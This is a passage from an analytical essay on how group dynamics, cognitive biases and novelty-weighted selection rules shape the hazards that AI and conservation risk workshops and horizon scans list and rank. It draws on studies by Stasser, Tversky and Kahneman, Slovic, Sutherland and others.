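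Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, because the best option becomes visible only when people combine what each of them knows separately. Stasser and Titus explain the failure partly by chance. The more people know a fact, the likelier it is that somebody will remember it and bring it up. If each person who knows a fact has the same independent chance p of mentioning it, and n people know it, then:

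chance that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows a fact independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it, the fact has a 76% chance of coming up when four people know it and a 97% chance when ten do. A second reason, according to Stasser and Titus, is that people tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. Repetition then widens the gap between shared and unshared information, because groups are also more likely to repeat arguments that everyone shares, as *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes.

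Later research has repeatedly confirmed the effect. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, pooled 72 studies of how teams share information. In the 23 that measured discussion time, the correlation between how many members knew something and how long the team discussed it was 0.69. It would have been near zero if teams had spent equal time on everything. In the four studies of tasks with no demonstrably correct answer, as is usual in a risk workshop, the correlation was 0.86. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites another meta-analysis, by Lu and colleagues, of 65 studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the relevant facts were split among members. Inviting more people doesn't seem to solve the problem, because larger groups talk for longer and spend a greater share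 of the time on what everyone knows.

In a risk workshop, this should favour well-known hazards, which is the opposite of the bias critics allege. Few people in the room know of a novel hazard, so it is less likely to come up and gets less time if it does.

But it can also hide hazards that are familiar to somebody. Suppose one of ten participants works on a customer help desk and hears about the same data leak every week. The other nine have never heard of it, but all ten have read about deepfakes. The group will probably talk about deepfakes. The leak is routine for the help desk worker, but in the discussion it has the same disadvantage as an exotic attack known to only one researcher. Most of the participants never learn of the leak, but a critic who sees the final list might conclude that they found it boring.

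The bias probably matters less in workshops that only have to make a list than it did in these experiments. The students had to agree on a single candidate, whereas a workshop can easily add an eleventh hazard to a list of ten. The bias should matter more when a group has to cut the list or agree on each entry, as in the Futures Wheel sessions that accepted an answer only if everyone found it plausible.

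Structuring the discussion helps to some extent. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams shared more information when they had a set procedure, such as an instruction to go through everything before deciding. They also found that teams of similar people shared more than mixed teams, which is a problem for organisers who invite a mixed group for its range of knowledge. As a simple precaution, organisers can ask everyone to write down their hazards before anybody speaks, then read out every list. The Delphi method gets a similar result by collecting answers separately.

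### Bias against novel ideas

Research on creativity also suggests that people are wary of novelty when they choose among ideas. *The selection of creative ideas after individual idea generation* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2010) found that people who had produced their own ideas tended to select the feasible and desirable ones at the expense of originality. *The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2012) found that participants who were made to feel uncertain showed a bias against creativity relative to practicality, even though people commonly say they want creative ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that highly novel proposals received lower scores in a real competition for research grants, where the researchers assigned proposals to evaluators at random.

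It is unclear how far these findings apply to hazards. The studies are about ideas that somebody hopes will succeed, and novelty is a reason to doubt that a product or research project will work. Evaluators might be more receptive to a novel hazard, because dismissing it could later make them look careless. Still, the studies make it harder to assume that people favour novelty whenever they judge ideas. If a final list is full of unfamiliar items, the rules the organisers applied afterwards are at least as likely an explanation as the participants' preferences.

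### Familiar failures that teams forget

Teams can also miss a common failure when nobody rewards novelty. Hospitals are a good place to test this because they keep records of what went wrong. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied a technique that engineers developed to find faults before they cause accidents. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team charts a process and lists how each step could fail. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a priority number and recommends changes.

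Two teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust did this for two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' lists with the trust's incident reports from the previous three years. Of the 22 reports that fitted the scope of the exercise, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were about missed doses and two were about prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Neither team had listed missed doses, which were the most commonly reported failure.

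Missed doses are a mundane hazard, and every nurse on the teams must have known that they happen, so a preference for surprising failures doesn't explain why the teams overlooked them. The chart may have been partly to blame, because a team that works along a chart asks how each step could go wrong and may not ask whether the step will take place. Twenty-two reports is a small number, but *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a similar result at a British radiotherapy centre, whose analysis failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents.

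Shebl and colleagues also found little relationship between how often the teams expected a failure and how often staff reported it. The teams gave one failure a probability score of nine, meaning once every three or four days, while the staff who reported incidents of that kind had rated a recurrence as "rare". The teams also expected injuries to be more serious than the reports described, possibly because they were imagining the worst case.

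Some of this mismatch may arise because hospital staff report only a small share of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems caught about 6% of the harmful events that a review of patients' records found. The low counts in the database are therefore weak evidence that the teams' probabilities were too high. But under-reporting can't explain why the teams' lists left out missed doses, which staff did report.

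The priority number also has a problem that affects how familiar hazards rank once they are on the list. A mild but frequent failure might score 3 for severity and 8 for probability, while a severe but rare one scores 8 and 3. If both score 8 for detection, each gets 192. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the frequent failure's total but only 24 to the rare one's. The scores are rankings, not measured quantities, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A team could easily move a frequent, mild failure above or below a rare, severe one by changing one score slightly.

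### Starting from incident records

Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources beyond their own experience, such as audits and incident databases. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a hospital trial that went further by linking a reporting system directly to the database of possible failures, so that the forward-looking analysis and the record of past events inform each other.

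The organiser of an AI risk workshop could do something similar with very little equipment. Before the session, somebody collects the past year's complaints, bug reports and security incidents, groups them by type, and notes which are still happening. The participants start from that list. It includes the data leak even if nobody remembers it or finds it interesting, and the help-desk worker doesn't have to raise it alone. The group can spend its time on why the old failures persist and what the records leave out.

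The records will leave out a lot. Staff don't report everything, public databases tend to include whatever attracted attention, and a new product like the death app has no history. For a new product, the organiser would have to use records from similar products, such as companion chatbots for a griefbot. People who see a list of old failures first may also think only of variations on them. The brainstorming experiment with the companion chatbot suggests that starting examples influence what people come up with.

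Participants could avoid that by writing their own lists before looking at the records. The organiser could then also roughly measure what the group overlooks by counting how many of last year's types of incident appear on nobody's list. For the hospital teams, the equivalent count was nine reports out of 22.

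## How surprising stories affect judgements of risk

After a workshop lists hazards, participants have to judge how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Critics suspect that they overrate strange and vivid failures on both counts. Psychologists have studied this kind of error since the early 1970s, mostly with students and in settings unrelated to AI.

### Hazards that come easily to mind

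People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this shortcut the availability heuristic and tested it in experiments with 877 people. In one, participants heard a list of 39 names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of the 99 people asked whether the list contained more women or more men, 80 chose the sex with the famous names, which was always the smaller group. Other participants, asked to write down the names they had heard, remembered about 12 of the 19 famous ones but only 8 of the 20 others.

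The shortcut usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Fame made the names memorable, and horror or strangeness might do the same for an AI failure.

The effect also shows up with real hazards. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked students how many Americans die each year from various causes. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and had them estimate the other 40 causes. Some of that group's average answers were far out:

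| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

(These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme answers.)

The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also gave higher estimates to dramatic causes than to quiet ones of similar frequency. A dramatic hazard can therefore rank too high even when people underestimate how many it kills. The students' estimate for homicide was less than half the true figure, yet they thought homicide killed about four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes killed twice as many as homicide.

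The first error may have little to do with vividness. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people start from some figure and adjust it too little. A second group, which was told that electrocution kills 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates than the first for 34 of the 41 causes of death. A facilitator who opens a workshop with a number could shift the estimates that participants give afterwards.

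News coverage is a plausible source of the second error. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a survey of two American newspapers. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide. With true death rates held constant, the correlation between people's estimates and the number of deaths reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues caution that the influence could also run the other way, with editors printing what readers already think important.

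Across all the causes, the students' estimates correlated at about 0.9 with the true figures on a logarithmic scale. But the true figures covered nearly a million-to-one range, so anyone who knew the large differences, such as that cancer kills more people than lightning, would do fairly well. The hazards on a workshop's shortlist probably span a much narrower range. In a separate experiment that asked which of two causes was deadlier, people often chose wrongly unless one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other.

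Warning people about the bias didn't help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that publicity and memorable examples distort such estimates and asked them to resist, but their answers were no better. In a second attempt, the researchers showed people earlier wrong answers and asked them to improve on them. About 54% of the warned group's answers were closer to the truth, against 52% of the unwarned group's. Reminding workshop participants about availability bias will therefore probably achieve very little, and organisers would do better to bring incident counts.

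### Dread and the unknown

Fear of a hazard depends on more than how many people it kills. In the late 1970s Slovic's research group asked several groups to rate the risk of various activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and members of a local club ranked it eighth. Experts rated nuclear power as much less risky than these groups did, but rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as more risky.

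To find out why, the researchers also had people rate hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping ratings that rise and fall together. Slovic's 1987 summary describes two main groups. "Dread risk" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or unfairly distributed. "Unknown risk" covers those that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The researchers repeated the survey in 1987 and got similar results.

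Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* applies these ideas to journalism. It describes people as more afraid of a hazard that kills many at once than of one that kills more people separately, and attributes much of the fear of new technologies to a lack of answers about them. An AI system that escapes its operators' control would score high on both dread and the unknown, while a chatbot that gives wrong tax advice would score low on both, no matter how many people it misled.

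This supports the critics less than it may seem to. Slovic reports that the public's ratings of risk followed dread much more closely than unfamiliarity. A panel that responds to dread may therefore rank a familiar catastrophe, such as nuclear war, above a new but minor hazard.

It also isn't clear that dread is a mistake. Someone may reasonably object more to a hazard that people can't avoid, or that could kill thousands in a day, than its annual death toll would suggest. A workshop that cares about these features can score them openly. But participants shouldn't let dread raise their estimate of how likely the hazard is, because dread isn't evidence of likelihood.

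### Convincing detail

A detailed story can seem more likely than its ending alone, although every added detail makes the story less likely. An invasion followed by a diplomatic break can't be more likely than a diplomatic break from any cause. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who had described availability, tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. In a similar test, students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North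 America. Other students gave a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

Different people answered the two versions, so a charitable explanation is that the longer one mentioned a cause the first group had not considered. A forecaster who had forgotten about Poland might sensibly raise the estimate when reminded of it. The first group's estimate would then have been too low because they overlooked a cause rather than because they reasoned badly. This is roughly the argument for writing scenarios in a workshop.

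But it can't explain the experiments in which the same people saw both options. The researchers described a woman named Linda, who had been politically active as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option. Doctors made the same kind of mistake, on average 91% of the time, when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood.

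Rewording the question makes this error much less common. When researchers asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only about a quarter did. A workshop could do the same by asking, for example, how many of 100 companies using a tool would have a given failure within a year.

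Detailed scenarios also make it hard to compare one dramatic failure with many dull ones. Suppose a story about a rogue AI agent has five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the previous one does (the numbers are invented). Each step sounds likely, but the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Suppose the same agent could also fail in ten dull ways, each independent and with a 2% chance. None sounds likely, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A group that discusses the story for an hour and skims the ten dull failures will probably get this comparison wrong.

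### Scenarios that add up to more than one

Imagining many scenarios can raise the probability people give to each one. Econlib (2006) describes consultants who offer scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, in which businesspeople imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this with political experts, who imagined different outcomes for Canada's unity and for the Japanese economy. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to the competing outcomes added up to more than one, so at least some were too high.

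The experts who otherwise forecast best are the most prone to this confusion. CXO Advisory's review of Tetlock's book lists it as the danger of open-mindedness, but also reports that open-minded experts outperformed dogmatic ones. Similarly, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts who put more effort into exploring how history might have gone differently ran a greater risk of giving too much probability to too many of the alternatives.

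An invented example shows how this could affect a workshop. A team estimates what its chatbot's first serious failure next year will be, so that only one answer can be right. It then spends an afternoon writing a scenario for each possibility and estimates again. The last column divides the new figures by their total:

| First serious failure | Before | After | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
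| None | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Data leak | 25% | 30% | 24% |
| Manipulating a user | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Unauthorised payment | 5% | 20% | 16% |
| Total | 100% | 125% | 100% |

The estimates must be wrong because they add up to 125%. Rescaling them to 100% doesn't restore the original estimates, because the unlikely failures gained more than the likely one. The unauthorised payment is now rated more than three times as probable as before, and the leak slightly less probable, although nobody has learned anything about either.

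Most risk workshops wouldn't notice if participants' estimates were too high in total, because they score each hazard separately. Several hazards can happen in the same year, so their probabilities can add up to more than one without any mistake. To check for this, an organiser could first ask for the probability of any serious failure, then have participants divide it among the possible failures, only one of which can come first. Psychologists running a later forecasting tournament took a similar precaution by training people to imagine more futures, but not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one.

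### Hazards missing from the sheet

People also give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree, a chart that branches from a failure into its possible causes. The failure was a car that would not start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three of the named branches removed, so the causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems".

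Everyone divided 100 starting failures among the branches they could see. People who noticed the cuts should have moved all the missing failures to "other". They moved only some of them:

| Group and branches cut | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if nothing were lost | "Other" in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
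| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

In the first row, the missing branches had accounted for 39 failures in 100, but "other" rose by only about 6. The students assigned the rest to the remaining branches, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43. Slovic and colleagues report that a second study found the same effect, and that people who saw a cut tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

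The paper describes the professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing failures as the students. This slightly understates the difference between the groups. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same cuts. Experience seems to have helped, but the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of the missing failures.

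The same thing could happen to readers of a workshop's report. Suppose that, on a full list, a board would attribute 40% of a product's expected harm to data leaks and outages, 50% to four novel hazards and 10% to "other". The organisers cut the leaks and outages because everyone knows about them. If the board behaves like the students, "other" rises from 10% to about 16%, when it should rise to 50% to cover the cut hazards. The four novel hazards now get about 84%, although the report contains no claim that they are so important. The students' results are probably the best experimental support for the critics' worry about final lists, and the effect doesn't require anybody in the workshop to prefer novelty.

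The way organisers divide a hazard also affects how important it seems. *Fault Trees* found that people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. If a workshop lists five exotic forms of prompt injection but puts every kind of data leak on one line, the layout itself may lead participants to overrate prompt injection.

Later researchers have argued about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, accepted that the missing probability doesn't fully move to "other" and tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, which would be availability again. They may be unsure what belongs in "other". Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Trust would make the participants' answers more reasonable, but workshop organisers would still have cause for concern, because a board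 has even more reason to trust an expert report than a student has to trust a diagram.

### Contrast with the surroundings

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer offer a more general account, salience theory. In their 2012 model, a person choosing between two options gives extra weight to the circumstances where their results differ most. A simple measure of that contrast is the difference between the two results divided by their sum.

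Suppose a manager can either repair a known leak or guard against a rare failure, which has a 1.5% chance of happening this year. If the manager repairs the leak, the company loses 8 units in an ordinary year and 108 if the rare failure happens. If the manager guards against the failure instead, the company loses 10 units either way. Repairing the leak is better on average, with an expected loss of 9.5 units rather than 10.

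The losses differ little in an ordinary year (8 against 10, a score of 2/18 ≈ 0.11) and much more in the rare failure (108 against 10, a score of 98/118 ≈ 0.83). Suppose the manager therefore gives the ordinary year only half its proper weight. The rare failure's effective probability then rises from 1.5% to about 3%. The expected loss after repairing the leak seems to be about 11, more than the 10 with the guard, so the manager chooses the guard.

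This explains how a correct probability can still lead to a poor choice. Unlike the Bayesian surprise that Itti and Baldi measured, the effect doesn't require the manager to learn anything new. But the theory is about contrast, and novelty is only one source of contrast. If the known leak could cost 108 units and the new failure made little difference, the manager would focus on the leak.

### What carries over to workshops

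Availability makes hazards seem more likely when people have met them recently, often or memorably. Those hazards can easily be familiar, so availability doesn't consistently favour novel ones. Slovic and colleagues cite research showing that people living on flood plains tended to treat the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst that could happen, and that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after a quake and then decline as memories fade. In both cases people neglected a danger they had not experienced lately, which is closer to the complaint that organisations fail to imagine new threats than to the complaint that they neglect familiar ones.

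A workshop's risk ratings should therefore depend partly on who attends. A help-desk worker who deals with leaks every week will probably find them easy to recall and rate them highly. A researcher who spends all day trying to make models misbehave may do the same for strange attacks. In a month when the news is full of deepfakes, everyone may overrate them.

Discussing a remote hazard can also make it seem less remote. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the scientists who drew public attention to hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. The public first praised them for their responsibility, but the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Of these cases, this is the closest historical parallel to an AI risk workshop, but it is an anecdote, so it can't show how much of the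 fear came from the scenarios and how much from reasonable doubt about a new technology.

Most of the experiments tested people individually, often on subjects they knew little about, whereas a workshop brings together people with some expertise. Averaging their scores can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but availability may bias everyone in the same direction. In the causes-of-death study, the two groups of students had different starting figures, yet their errors about particular causes correlated at 0.91, even after allowing for the general tendency to overrate rare ones. Averaging the two groups' estimates would therefore have left these errors almost unchanged.

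Structured methods might do more, depending on the method. Anonymous Delphi rounds stop a good storyteller from dominating the discussion. But a scoring sheet can't correct a judgement that was inflated before anyone wrote it down, as the severity scores from Shebl and colleagues' hospital teams suggest.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these effects directly in an AI risk workshop. The nearest evidence is Saeri and colleagues' finding that experts worried more about overreliance on AI than its severity rating would suggest, but overreliance is not a sensational hazard.

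An organiser could test the effect of vivid stories directly and at little cost. They would take several hazards whose frequency is known from incident records and write two accounts of each, one vivid and one plain, with the same facts. For each hazard, half the participants, chosen at random, would read the vivid account and the rest the plain one. Participants would score the hazard's likelihood and severity alone, then again after discussion. If the vivid accounts led to higher scores at first and the difference remained after discussion, the critics would have evidence from an actual workshop that vivid stories affect judgements of risk. Including both old and new hazards would also show whether vivid accounts raise the scores of new ones more.

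## How horizon scans select issues

After participants judge a set of hazards, the organisers have to cut it to a short list. Many horizon scans have written rules for this, and under some of them familiarity counts against an item, regardless of what participants would have preferred. The best-documented example is the annual conservation scan that William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge has led since 2009.

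### The conservation scan for 2026

Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues report in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* that 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues that might affect conservation in the next 5–10 years and were, ideally, largely unknown. They consulted about 700 other people and made 96 submissions in total. The organisers ruled six out of scope and merged some duplicates, which left 88.

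Each participant then privately gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 that combined its novelty and potential impact. The organisers handed out the list in three different orders so that tired scorers would not all neglect the same issues. They converted each person's scores to ranks.

At the shortlisting stage, the organisers replaced one issue that raised ethical concerns and another that an earlier scan had covered. They also flagged three issues as too well known, because more than 55% of participants had heard of each. Participants could argue for keeping a well-known issue, or one ranked below 37th, if they thought it significant enough. They kept one issue this way, but Sutherland and colleagues don't specify whether it was well known or low-ranked. Thirty-five issues went forward.

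Before the workshop, each participant looked into four or five issues that other people had submitted. All 26 met in September 2025, three of them online. They discussed the 35 issues and scored each one again, on the same criteria, at the end of its discussion. The 15 with the highest median rank made the final list. (The median is the middle value, so one or two extreme scorers can't move it far.)

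The final list includes plastic cables that drones leave behind in Ukraine, the effect of weight-loss drugs on farmland, and the possibility of "mirror" cells built from reversed versions of natural molecules. Some entries are opportunities more than hazards, such as small AI models that can recognise species without an internet connection.

The organisers ruled six submissions out of scope before anybody scored them, all about changes in funding. Sutherland and colleagues explain that these changes are happening now and are "already widely discussed and well-known", so they don't qualify as horizon issues. They evidently didn't think the subject trivial, since they mention record global cuts to science and conservation budgets. This is a very clear case of selection against a familiar hazard. But the organisers were open about it, and they discuss the cuts in the article's conclusion, so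 only someone who reads just the 15 headings would miss them.

A familiar hazard can still be selected if it has recently become much worse, which the organisers call a step change, or if someone identifies a little-known aspect of it. For example, conservationists have worried about deep-sea mining for years, and the 2026 list includes its effects on seabed microbes. A hazard that does the same damage every year does not qualify on either ground.

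### One score for two qualities

Sutherland and Ockendon write in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that novelty is "extremely important" in a good issue but must be balanced against a realistic chance of significant impact. Each participant decides how to strike that balance when scoring. They don't have to say how much novelty would make up for a smaller impact, and readers can't work it out from the results.

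Suppose a panel of 20 people considers three AI hazards. Two are familiar: fraud and discrimination. The third is that purchasing agents from rival companies might jam each other's orders, which only four of the 20 have heard of. All the numbers here are invented, and the last two columns show what happens if a participant gives novelty 30% or 60% of the weight:

| Hazard | Have heard of it | Novelty | Impact | Score at 30% | Score at 60% |
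|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fraud | 20 of 20 | 50 | 900 | 645 | 390 |
| AI discrimination | 19 of 20 | 100 | 800 | 590 | 380 |
| Jammed orders | 4 of 20 | 900 | 300 | 480 | 660 |

If w is the weight on novelty, then:

score = w × novelty + (1 − w) × impact

Fraud scores 900 − 850w and jammed orders score 300 + 600w, so the scores are equal when w is about 0.41. Any participant who gives novelty more weight than that will rank jammed orders first, even if they believe that fraud would have three times the impact.

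Two participants could therefore agree on every fact about these hazards and still rank them in opposite orders because they disagree about how much novelty should count. To the organisers, this would look like a disagreement about the hazards, but discussing the hazards for longer wouldn't settle it.

*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) combines even more criteria in a single score. Its 14 participants scored each of 51 issues out of 1,000, giving low marks to "familiar, less pressing or unlikely issues". A low mark could mean that an issue was already familiar, that it could wait, or that it probably wouldn't happen, and a government department would want to respond very differently to each. The participants also recorded whether they had heard of each issue, so the organisers can check how closely the marks followed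 familiarity.

Converting scores to ranks also loses information about how large the differences between issues are. An issue that a participant thinks is far more important than all the others will be just one place ahead of the second. However, the conversion keeps participants who use the whole scale from having more influence than those who use only a narrow part of it.

The obvious fix is for participants to score novelty and impact separately, and for organisers to publish both scores and any weights used to combine them. A scan could still favour novel issues, but readers could see if, for example, fraud scored 900 for impact and was dropped because it was already well known.

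### The 55% rule

In the invented panel, the 55% rule flags any hazard that at least 12 of the 20 people have heard of. The panel therefore drops fraud and discrimination, however high their scores, unless someone successfully argues for keeping them, but it keeps jammed orders.

The real scan used this rule in addition to a score that already counted familiarity against an issue. Judging by the figures, the shortlist probably had 37 issues before the organisers removed the three well-known ones and the participants kept one of them (37 − 3 + 1 = 35). If so, those three had reached the top half of the 88 despite being well known, presumably because they scored highly for impact. The rule would then apply mostly to familiar hazards that participants consider serious, because the scoring would already have eliminated the less serious ones.

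The cut-off is also abrupt. With 26 participants, an issue is safe from removal if 14 of them have heard of it but not if 15 have, so one person's answer can determine the outcome. Having heard of an issue is also a low bar, since a participant who once saw a headline about it counts the same as one who has spent ten years on it.

The rule seems sensible for planning a day's discussion, because time at these meetings is short. The South African group allowed ten minutes for each of 24 issues and needed a seven-hour meeting. But the rule is a poor way to decide what a board should worry about, because a hazard everybody has heard of may still have no effective control.

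The option to keep an issue makes the rule less strict, but someone still has to speak up for a familiar hazard, whereas an unfamiliar issue with the same score goes through without anyone defending it. An organiser could reverse this by keeping any well-known issue that ranks in the top ten for impact unless the group votes to drop it.

### What became of earlier choices

Sutherland and Ockendon trace the scans to a failure of foresight about biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce them, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland thought they could have anticipated the issue if they had been looking.

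In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) checked how the 15 issues from the first scan had developed in the scientific literature and the news over the following decade. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects, one had had low effects, and three had not emerged. Because 11 of the 15 had at least moderate effects, the results are evidence against the idea that a preference for novelty fills these lists with far-fetched issues.

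The review is weaker evidence that the scan picked the right 15 issues. Several of the reviewers had a stake in the result, and coverage in journals and newspapers measures attention at least as much as harm. More importantly, the review followed only the issues that the scan had chosen. A list of 15 well-known problems from 2009, such as overfishing and deforestation, would surely have done at least as well. Testing the selection would require following the rejected issues too. The 2026 scan would suit such a test, because participants scored roughly 70 issues that didn't make the final list. If by 2036 the three issues judged too well known have done more damage than most of the 15, the critics will have a strong argument.

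Hits and misses are hard to count because a warning may help to prevent what it warns about. The 2016 scan warned of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, which an international agreement that took effect in 2021 now bans for at least 16 years. A simple tally would count this as an issue that never materialised. It's unclear whether the scan contributed to the agreement, and Sutherland and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether listing an issue affects what happens to it. The 2019 review found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the 2009 issues and more involved in them, but that could have happened without a scan.

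The 2016 scan also listed artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, along with the question of who was considering its environmental effects. Ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues judge that this issue has developed rapidly. They give the fairly modest examples of AI identifying species, sorting images and sound recordings, and making maps. They worry that money will go to large organisations that can do research remotely, at the expense of local knowledge and field skills. None of this requires superintelligence, so they are a little generous in counting it as a development of the original issue. Still, three of the 15 issues for 2026 are about AI, and an ecologist who took the 2016 item seriously would have been better prepared than one who dismissed it.

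### Horizon scans about AI

Organisers of scans on AI have adopted similar criteria. In *A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education*, by Beard, Roehrick and colleagues, 27 experts reduced 72 issues to 14. The researchers wanted to identify neglected issues, and they deliberately removed immediate concerns that already had broad agreement and high-level attention.

The researchers assessed novelty and importance separately. In an early round, participants rated issues for likelihood, timescale and novelty, which helped the researchers to separate issues on the horizon from those already well known. Only the 40 issues left after this round and two workshops received a score for importance. The researchers then standardised each person's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the spread. This preserves the size of the gaps in importance between issues, which converting the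 scores to ranks would lose. But issues dropped early for being well known never received an importance score, so nobody can check how many important issues the filter removed.

The final 14 still included familiar hazards, such as the risk to students' privacy and the loss of basic skills when students hand their work to AI. This may be partly because of how participants worded their entries. Beard and colleagues asked them to avoid very broad topics, which tend to be well known and too vague to act on. The privacy entry accordingly concerns the risk to students if universities don't provide protected settings, or "sandboxes", in which to experiment with AI. A familiar hazard is probably more likely to pass a novelty filter if its entry describes a specific version of it and a specific remedy.

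The same is true of the two AI issues in the South African list. One concerns planners and regulators who accept AI-written environmental reports without expert checks. The complaint that AI systems invent facts is old, but Seymour and colleagues treat the growing use of these systems in environmental assessments as a step change.

Horizon scans of AI can select familiar issues as well as novel ones. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2026) lists 12 issues that 33 participants identified in the military use of AI to augment human performance, including the ordinary problem of training people to accept AI and work with it.

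Familiarity can also lower an item's rating in scans that don't remove items. GESDA, a foundation in Geneva that tries to anticipate scientific advances, rates research topics for their "Anticipation Potential". GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence* gives generative AI a limited score partly because the field is mature and its impact relatively clear, even though people regard it as transformative. GESDA rates fields of research, not hazards, and the score's name accurately describes what it measures. But a minister who saw only the score could easily think that generative AI needs little attention.

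### A survey with no novelty criterion

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a useful contrast, because its list of risks was fixed and nobody could drop one for being too well known. The table shows the five risks that the experts rated most severe if organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses:

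| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as deception or weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers release unsafe systems.

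The rankings only partly fit the bias that critics describe. Discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, the three risks that MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes as familiar, all fell outside the top five, even though the study had no rule that would cause such a bias. But misinformation, which MIT Sloan counts among the well-known challenges, came fifth, only 0.05 points behind dangerous capabilities, and overreliance on AI, which MIT calls emerging, ranked near the bottom for severity. The experts also scored each risk on the assumption that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. Under that assumption, environmental harm, a long-standing concern, had the same 12% chance of catastrophe as dangerous capabilities.

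Even if every emerging risk had ranked above every familiar one, that wouldn't be enough to show bias, because the emerging risks might be worse. The experts were estimating harm over the next five years, and a hazard that has done little damage so far can be more likely than a familiar one to do enormous damage later.

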